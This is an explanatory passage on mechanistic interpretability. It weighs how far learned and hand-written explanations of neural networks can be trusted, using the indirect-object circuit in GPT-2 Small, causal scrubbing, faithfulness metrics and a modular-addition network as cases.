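# How far to trust learned and hand-written explanations of a neural network's internals

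## What it means to explain a model's internals, and the two ways of doing it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure called gradient descent sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly changing them to reduce the network's error on examples. Someone who has the finished file can read every weight and repeat every multiplication exactly, and still not know how the multiplications combine to translate a sentence or recall a capital city. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this by studying the numbers a network computes between input and output.

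Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat an explanation as an answer to a "why" question that also compresses what it explains. A person could use this shorter description to predict what the network will do on new inputs. The description must also be one that a person can follow, since a zip file compresses its contents well but doesn't help anyone understand them.

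### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one point in the stack, for one token position, is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

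Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a running total travels up the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all layers communicate. Leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_{ℓ−1} is the stream on arrival and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Unrolled over all layers, the stream is a plain sum: the original token vectors plus everything that every part has written so far. Because it is a sum, a researcher can speak of one part's contribution and take it out.

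Attention has several heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the residual stream at one token position to another. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", only attention can bring information about the Colosseum to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of σ's output is one MLP neuron. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

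A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that a researcher takes to represent one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". This makes it a proposal about the model, whereas a neuron is part of the model itself. The definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions and tentatively settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they called this definition slightly circular.

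Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, so explaining a network takes more than labelling its neurons. The best-known proposed explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons, or more generally more than its space has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors showed this happening in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its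 neighbours, but this does little harm when features rarely occur together. A space with n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so high-dimensional spaces have far more room for superposition than a plane does.

We don't yet know whether large language models work this way. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The hypothesis has still shaped several of the tools researchers now use. If it is true, neurons are the wrong units to interpret, and researchers need a way to find better ones.

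### Who fixed the content

A learned explanation comes from training a second model on the first, so gradient descent sets its content. For example, a probe is a small classifier that takes the first model's activations as input, and training determines which directions in them it uses. In a hand-written explanation, a person describes what the model does and ties the description to named parts of it. For example, a person might explain that one attention head copies each token's identity to the next position, and that a later head uses the copy to find what followed the same word earlier in the text.

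Many explanations are partly hand-written and partly learned. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes a method called distributed alignment search, in which a person writes down a simple algorithm and gradient descent searches for the directions in the network's activations that play the role of each variable. Conversely, training can select which of a model's connections to keep, and a person can then come up with an explanation of what they do. Even a method that looks wholly automatic relies on some human theory. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, anyone who uses one assumes that features are rarely active and lie along straight directions. It is therefore useful to ask which parts of an explanation came from a person and which came from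 an optimiser.

### Removing, swapping and scoring

Both kinds of explanation face much the same tests. One is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. If researchers set one attention head's output to zero and the model no longer completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the head mattered. Since zero has no special meaning inside a network, many researchers instead substitute the part's average value over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that both versions are imprecise. The activation may have carried the information that the sentence is English, that it concerns a place, and that the place is the Colosseum, and ablation destroys all of it at once.

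Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and copies it into a run on a second prompt that differs in one respect. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 activation at the token "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's answer changed from Rome to Paris. They had also read the same activation without changing the run, by converting it directly into vocabulary scores, and found "France" in first place and "Paris" in third. The swap shows that the model can use the information that the reading found at that point.

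The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a working run into a broken one tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse copy tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give different results because, if either of two heads can do a job, damaging one changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where backup parts made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

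Two scores are common. Reconstruction error measures how far an activation rebuilt by a trained object is from the true one. If the true activation is (3, 1) and the rebuilt one is (2, 1), the squared error is 1. The faithfulness score measures how much of a behaviour remains when only a circuit is running, where a circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections thought to carry out that behaviour. If the logit for "Rome" is 4 higher than the logit for "Paris" in the full model, 0 higher with everything ablated, and 3 higher with only the circuit running, the circuit's score is 75 per cent. Barez and colleagues say the typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

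### The same answer by different steps

A perfect score would still leave something out. Sorting shows what. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and slides it back to its place among those before it. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it to the front. Given the list 3, 2, 4, 1, they proceed like this:

| | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
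| After pass 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| After pass 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Someone who explains an insertion-sort program as selection sort will predict every output correctly but be wrong about how the program works. Changing the list while the program runs exposes the error. If the last number is overwritten with 0 after the first pass, insertion sort still finishes in order (0, 2, 3, 4). Selection sort ends with 1, 0, 2, 4 because it never goes back to a position it has filled.

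*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting to introduce mechanistic faithfulness, the question of whether an explanation follows the same steps as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a similar concept, explanatory faithfulness, as the degree to which the explanation's intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses the same distinction and adds that somebody must first divide the model into meaningful components, because otherwise there are no steps to compare.

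How much an explanation's flaws matter depends on what it is for. Olah argues that an explanation that only describes what an activation contains can be clumsy without misleading anyone about the computation. One that replaces the computation can match it on familiar inputs through a different mechanism, then behave differently on unfamiliar ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports such a mismatch in a small logical model whose true mechanism the researchers knew. The trained replacement reproduced the model's behaviour but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps.

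### When the explainer does the work

Suppose a researcher trains a second network to predict from a model's layer-5 activations whether a sentence is grammatical, and its predictions are highly accurate. The model may have already computed grammaticality by layer 5, so that the second network only read off the result. Or layer 5 may still have encoded the words of the sentence, and the second network computed grammaticality from them. The accuracy would be the same in both cases. The central worry about learned explanations is that a flexible enough explainer can do the computation itself, and the researcher will then attribute that computation to the model.

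The first thing to check about an explainer is its capacity, meaning how many different input-output patterns it can be fitted to. A lookup table with a row for every example can fit any labels. A linear classifier on activations of 1,000 numbers can too, if it has at most 1,001 examples to fit and they don't line up in some special way. Testing on fresh examples catches this kind of memorising, but not an explainer that has learned a real rule the model never used, so researchers also keep the explainer small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that when several explanations fit the data equally well, the chance of landing on a spurious one rises with the size and complexity of the set being searched.

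The other early defence is the random baseline, which is the score the same method gets on a network that has learned nothing. The best-known early use concerned saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced its weights with random ones block by block, starting from the output end. A map that explains the classifier should change as the classifier loses what it learned. Maps from plain gradients (how much the class score would move if each pixel changed) did change, and so did maps from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back, stayed the same throughout. In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, so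 there was no real relation between picture and label to learn. The Guided Backpropagation maps for handwritten digits still highlighted most of the digit.

Nobody had noticed this because the maps looked right. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no training and no model, and the two were strikingly similar. With another method, Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the ranking of pixels by signed importance had stopped correlating with the original ranking almost immediately.

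*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reran the test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. The earlier results for particular methods are therefore less conclusive than they seemed, since a pass or fail against a random baseline may not carry over from one task to another.

The idea has spread well beyond pictures, and early studies of probes had used it too. *The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Its own demonstration applies a simple probe to 300 film-review sentences run through BERT, a language model, with random weights and no training. The probe still told positive sentences from negative ones with better than trivial accuracy, because random weights scramble the information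 about the words without erasing it. The paper also collects reports that sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and attempts to match algorithms to models have produced plausible findings in random networks.

For a circuit, the baseline can be a set of random parts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches its chosen attention heads and then an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit, and counts an effect only if the chosen heads do better. Beating such a baseline is a minimal requirement, as *The Dead Salmons* concedes. It shows that the result depends on something the network learned or on those particular heads, but several wrong explanations could also meet it.

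### What the person chooses

A hand-written explanation has no weights to fit, and once written down it can clearly be wrong. But the researcher has already had freedom in choosing the task, the test and the interpretation. The choice of prompts, for example, affects which parts of the model a test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the parts that distinguish the two people, but misses any part that recognises political leaders in general, because that part behaves the same in both runs. Someone who forgets this will mistake part of the mechanism for the whole. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that results are sensitive to methodological details. A researcher who tries twenty prompt pairs and reports the clearest has used a lot of freedom that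 a parameter count doesn't measure.

It is easy to find something interesting in a model's internals. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues gave 13 philosophy graduate students with no machine-learning background a method for reading a model's intermediate layers. Of the ten who finished, nine found hints of potentially interesting behaviour on their own prompts. One wrote a list of gendered pairs ending in "pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high in the middle layers, before the model's final prediction of what was presumably "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw any firm conclusion about the model from this. The workshop was small, and professionals have better habits, but Barez and colleagues describe related problems in the published literature: hand-picked examples, missing baselines, and a tendency to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

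Some of this choice is unavoidable. How precise an explanation should be depends on what its user wants to do, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation reflects its author's theory and purposes. Researchers can, however, state their choices and vary them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find that they seldom do. Most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single moment in its training, so when someone reports a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, readers typically cannot tell whether the same model trained from a different random start would have it.

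## Circuits written by hand for language models

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and traced it through the model by hand. As far as they knew, nobody had explained a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output on this scale before. Other researchers have been re-testing the account ever since, which makes it a good case for judging how far to trust a hand-written circuit.

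The team wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Each name, place and object was a single token, so all prompts from one template lined up token by token. They scored the model by its logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the other name. Across 100,000 prompts this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time. This test is lenient because it compares only two names. The right name's average probability was 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model in its own run of the task.

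A simple procedure solves all of these prompts by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out any name that occurs more than once, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the model's attention heads carry out these steps.

### Tracing the answer backwards

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. At each stage, they looked for the heads that fed the ones they had just identified. For comparison, they used prompts with the same grammar but three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name repeats, so activations from these prompts lack the information needed for the task.

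Ordinary activation patching could not separate the stages. A change to one head also changes the later heads that read from it, so a researcher cannot tell whether the first head writes the answer itself or passes something to another head that does. The team therefore devised path patching, which tests one route at a time:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and save every head's output from both runs.
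2. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its saved output except the one under test, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what now arrives at the chosen destination, for example the final residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with the recorded value placed at the destination. Let everything after that point compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

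Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, the change can reach the destination only along the residual stream or through MLPs. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model's output depended on what that route carried.

Three heads stood out when the output was the destination: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). At the last word of the prompt, they put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, the team took the vector for a name, passed it through each head's weights as if the head were attending to nothing else, and converted the result into vocabulary scores. The name was in the top five more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team called the three heads Name Mover heads. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lowered the score of whatever name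 they attended to.

The team next asked why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John. An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at each position up to that point, then copies value vectors from the positions that match. Using path patching into the Name Movers' queries, the team found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the Name Movers' attention away from John, the subject of the sentence, and named them S-Inhibition heads. Path patching into the values of these four heads then led the team to heads that detect the repeated name.

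| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and supply a similar record |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring that record to the last word and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
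| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Make up for the Name Movers when those are missing |

Some of what the team found was not in the three-step procedure. For example, the S-Inhibition heads mostly pass on a pointer to the position where "John" first appeared, rather than the name itself. The researchers tested the two separately by patching in outputs from altered prompts. With a random name in the same position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the same name but the two positions swapped, it fell to −0.99, which means the model gave the wrong name the higher logit.

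When the team ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. The researchers guessed that this backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but did not test the idea. Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like Name Movers, while one tends to copy the wrong name.

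The finished circuit has 26 attention heads. It doesn't explain the MLPs, which the team left running unchanged. The model can still do the task if any one MLP other than the first is removed, but it fails if all the later ones are removed together. So the circuit describes how attention moves information but leaves a good deal of the computation in between unexplained.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

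Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name prompts from the same template. The logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives a faithfulness score of 87 per cent.

They knew that this was not enough. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms for a task and either one will do. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score and has missed half of the explanation. The missing half shows up if the researcher damages the known mechanism in both places, since the circuit then fails while the full model carries on. This is the idea behind completeness. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for any set of the circuit's parts. The circuit is complete if

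|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every possible K. Even 26 heads have over 67 million subsets, so the team could only sample. When they chose K at random, or removed one whole class of heads, the gaps were small. When they built K one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

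Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary parts. For each part, there must be some set K of other parts such that removing the part makes a clear difference once K has been removed. Every part passed, though for some the difference was only about 1 per cent of the original score.

As a baseline, the team also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative heads or the less clear-cut duplicate detectors. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, so on faithfulness alone it did better than the full circuit. Removing heads at random showed that it was less complete, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The original paper therefore already contained strong evidence that the full circuit was unfinished, and the team acknowledged this.

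### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues did this work, soon proposed a stricter test. *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, objects to mean ablation because an average activation may be unlike anything the model produces on a real input. It uses resampling instead, taking the replacement activation from a real run on another input. The method also tests the whole hypothesis at once, including what each part is supposed to compute.

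One of its illustrations is a network that receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. The test goes as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph, with a node for each variable, an arrow wherever one variable depends on another, and a link from each node to a part of the model.
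2. Take a test input, say (5, 6, 7), and work back from the output. At each node, find the other inputs that are interchangeable under the hypothesis. A's activation should depend only on whether the first number exceeds 3, so it can come from a run on (8, 0, 4).
3. Choose one of the permitted inputs at random, then do the same for whatever feeds that node. Only the first number should matter to A, so the other two numbers that A receives can come from yet another input. C's activation can come from any input at all.
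4. Run the model on this patchwork and measure its loss, the error that training minimises. Average over many test inputs and compare with the intact model.

If the hypothesis is right, these swaps leave the loss unchanged. If A also responds to the size of the first number, and the model uses that information, the loss rises.

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The scrubbed model recovered 88 per cent of the performance when the hypothesis included an account of how the first two heads get their information, 84 per cent when it included an account of the third head instead, and 72 per cent when it included both.

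These percentages sound better than they are, and "72 per cent explained" would be a misleading summary. The intact model's loss was 0.0003, and the loss after shuffling the labels, which is the zero point of the scale, was 4.30. A recovery of 72 per cent therefore leaves a loss of about 1.2. Only 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would do better, with a loss of about 0.57. The explanation may still be informative, because the intact model is extremely confident and a few confident mistakes raise the loss a lot.

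The second case was induction. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text: after "Mr Dursley", it helps the model complete "Mrs Durs" with "ley". *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the usual explanation in a two-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. According to that explanation, the head's query contains only the current token, its key contains only the previous token (which an earlier head has copied forward), and its value contains only the token to be predicted. The researchers scrubbed each claim separately, then all three together, and revised the hypothesis four times:

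| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets the head match up to three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Specifies what three of those heads do | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

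The researchers ended with the last version even though its score was lower. The 91 per cent came from leaving some heads alone, and so unexplained. In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36). If errors multiply like this in general, an explanation with ten steps that are each 90 per cent right would recover about 35 per cent. A long hand-written explanation checked one step at a time could then be much less accurate as a whole than any of its steps.

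A co-author of the indirect-object paper later scrubbed its circuit too. The model kept about half of its logit difference when the MLPs were free to act on every path, and 22 per cent when only direct connections between the circuit's heads remained. The variation across prompts was larger than these averages, so neither figure is precise, but both are far below the original 87 per cent. The drop probably occurred because resampling does more damage than averaging, and because scrubbing tests the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves.

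A wrong hypothesis can also pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which of them a part detects. An explanation that omits heads that work against the right answer can also look better than it should, because scrubbing disables those heads. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote in the comments that they no longer knew what the percentages meant. In a later comment, Buck Shlegeris, a team member, argued that nobody had produced a highly faithful explanation of anything outside toy models, and that the group was right to stop trying. Others replied that explanations of some toy models had held up well under scrubbing.

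### Scores that change with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the 87 per cent figure in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then re-ran the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit with different settings. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Cutting individual connections gave much higher scores than removing whole heads. The version closest to the circuit as originally described, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning that the right name had a larger lead over the wrong one in the circuit than in the full model.

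The score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average 538. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which is the more conservative choice here but hides how much the scores vary between prompts. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent and wide variation among the rest, so the circuit often fails to match the model on a given sentence even though it matches on average.

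Part of the problem is that different ablations remove different information. Averaging over three-name prompts preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose which one. Setting activations to zero destroys that information, so a circuit that passes this test must include whatever produces it. Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in a tiny transformer built from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Cutting it by resampling changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the model, so whether it belongs to the "true" circuit depends on the ablation. Algorithms that search for circuits automatically had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once they were scored against the answer for the right ablation. The 87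 per cent therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, and is not comparable with a score from a paper that used another procedure.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the single score with three strict statistical tests. If a circuit is equivalent to the model, each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to the performance of the whole model. Removing any connection from the circuit should also matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to it.

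Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits that people had programmed into transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. The programmed circuits did well. Among the found circuits, they list two strict passes for an induction circuit, one for a circuit that completes Python documentation, and none for the indirect-object circuit. The tests are demanding, and Shi and colleagues stress that the published circuits are still far from random selections of parts. Deleting a fifth of the connections in two of these circuits hardly affected how well they matched the model, so they had included unnecessary connections.

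### Adding a sentence about Mary

All of these tests used prompts much like the ones that had produced the circuit. A good explanation should also predict what the model does on different prompts. Wang and colleagues began to test this by adding a sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, this should cause more errors. The model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4 per cent). This result supports the explanation, although they concede that someone could have found these examples without it.

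But the three-step procedure predicts a worse failure than that, because when both names repeat, crossing out repeated names leaves nothing to output. The model still answered correctly about three times in four. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* with two sets of 200 prompts, one with a single extra mention of Mary and one with two.

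| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| One extra mention of Mary | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Two extra mentions | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model got worse with each mention, but the circuit still did well on a task that its supposed algorithm cannot do. It did well because of how it was tested. To run the circuit alone, the researchers ablate every path outside it. The second "John" is the only name with a path into the duplicate detectors, because no other name repeated in the original prompts. The ablation therefore removes the evidence that Mary's name also repeats, so the circuit always suppresses John, who is always the wrong answer. In the full model, several of the same heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

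This hand-written explanation has a problem that people worry about in learned ones, which is that the explainer supplies the answer itself. The researchers trained nothing, but their choice of which paths to keep contained the answer. A prompt format with only one repeated name could never have revealed this.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for one added mention of Mary and 20 for two. The enlarged circuits reached 77 and 78 per cent of the model's logit difference. How the model chooses between two repeated names is still only partly clear. It does much better when Mary comes first in the sentence, and head 2.2 attends more to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues count these results as surprisingly good generalisation, which is fair for the heads. But the description of what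 the heads compute needs rewriting, because someone who had learned only the three-step procedure would have predicted the model's behaviour wrongly.

### Human choices and refutable claims

The researchers chose a task with a clear answer because they expected to succeed with it, a habit that Redwood Research's companion article calls "streetlight interpretability". They also chose the prompt templates. The logit difference varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40 per cent, and the researchers suspect that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates and that they found the most active one.

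The team's choice of ablation nearly misled them. In an early version of the work, they replaced activations with averages over prompts from the task itself. A name repeats in all of those prompts, so the averages still contained that fact, and removing the Induction and Duplicate Token heads seemed to do little. These heads looked important only after the team switched to prompts with three different names. The choice of score matters too. Lawrence Chan, who worked on causal scrubbing and later reviewed the Redwood Research article, thinks the circuit is probably overfitted to the average logit difference. The circuit does not match the model well if one instead measures the difference between them on each prompt, so that errors in opposite directions no longer cancel.

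Finally, the researchers had to decide when to stop. They counted a head as a backup head if its effect was above 2 per cent, a threshold they call arbitrary. They skipped some checks on the duplicate detectors for lack of time, and never fully explained why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do, because many parts of the model each seemed to contribute a little.

A defender of hand-written circuits can answer that all these faults came to light because the circuits made definite claims that could be tested. The claim that the model crosses out repeated names can fail, for example, while the claim that Name Movers copy names still holds. When the usual explanation of induction recovered only 35 per cent, researchers could see from the separate scores that the query was the worst part, so they knew what to fix. It would be harder to say which part of a trained map had failed, and such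 maps have even matched this same algorithm to models with random weights. This is a good reply, but testable claims help only if someone tests them, and few circuits have had as much scrutiny as this one. Researchers also have freedom in how they repair an explanation, since they can nearly always raise its score by allowing a few more paths.

More recent hand-built work often makes a narrower claim about what one kind of head does. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, for example, separates heads that copy single tokens from heads that carry the meaning of a whole word. To tell them apart, the paper patches a head's output into an unrelated text. If this makes the next token of the copied word more likely, the head is copying something. If it also makes the token after that more likely, the paper infers that the head carries the whole word. It then tests the distinction outside the patching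 experiment by ablating each kind of head on a task that requires copying meanings.

Researchers still use the indirect-object circuit as a benchmark, including for language-model agents that try to explain other models, but it is now too famous to work well as one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads and gives numbers for individual heads, though it wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. An agent that produces the published circuit may be remembering it, so its agreement with Wang and colleagues is weak evidence that either explanation is right.

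## Small models worked out in full, and explanations turned into proofs

Nobody can run GPT-2 Small on every prompt it might receive, so a test of its indirect-object circuit covers only a sample. Researchers can test a network trained on a small mathematical task on every input. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 has only 12,769 possible inputs. If a complete hand-written explanation is possible for any network, it should be possible for one this simple.

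### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. A clock does it with p = 12, which is why three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113 and worked out its method from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles:

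1. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, the first layer of weights represents a as cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(2πk(a+b)/p) and sin(2πk(a+b)/p), following the school identity cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for sines.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), added up over the frequencies.

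A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the right remainder. If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, for example, the sum is 8 and the right remainder is 1.

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
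| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Those wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding all three frequencies increases the margin to 3.5. The trained network used five of the 56 frequencies available to it.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Over all inputs the network produces about 1.4 million logits, and Nanda and colleagues explained 95 per cent of their variance with a formula that has five fitted coefficients, one per frequency. They picked the five frequencies after looking at the weights, but a formula this small has very little capacity to fit a pattern that isn't there. The weights are also evidence for the account. It predicts that the matrix from the 512 MLP neurons to the logits should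 contain ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and removing these leaves under 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Keeping only these ten directions in the MLP's output halved the loss, while removing them and keeping everything else made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

The explanation also helped the team understand grokking, in which networks like this one first memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, get new ones right. They measured how well the five frequencies did on their own during training and found that the circle method had been building up for thousands of passes through the data before accuracy on new examples jumped.

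### The clock and the pizza

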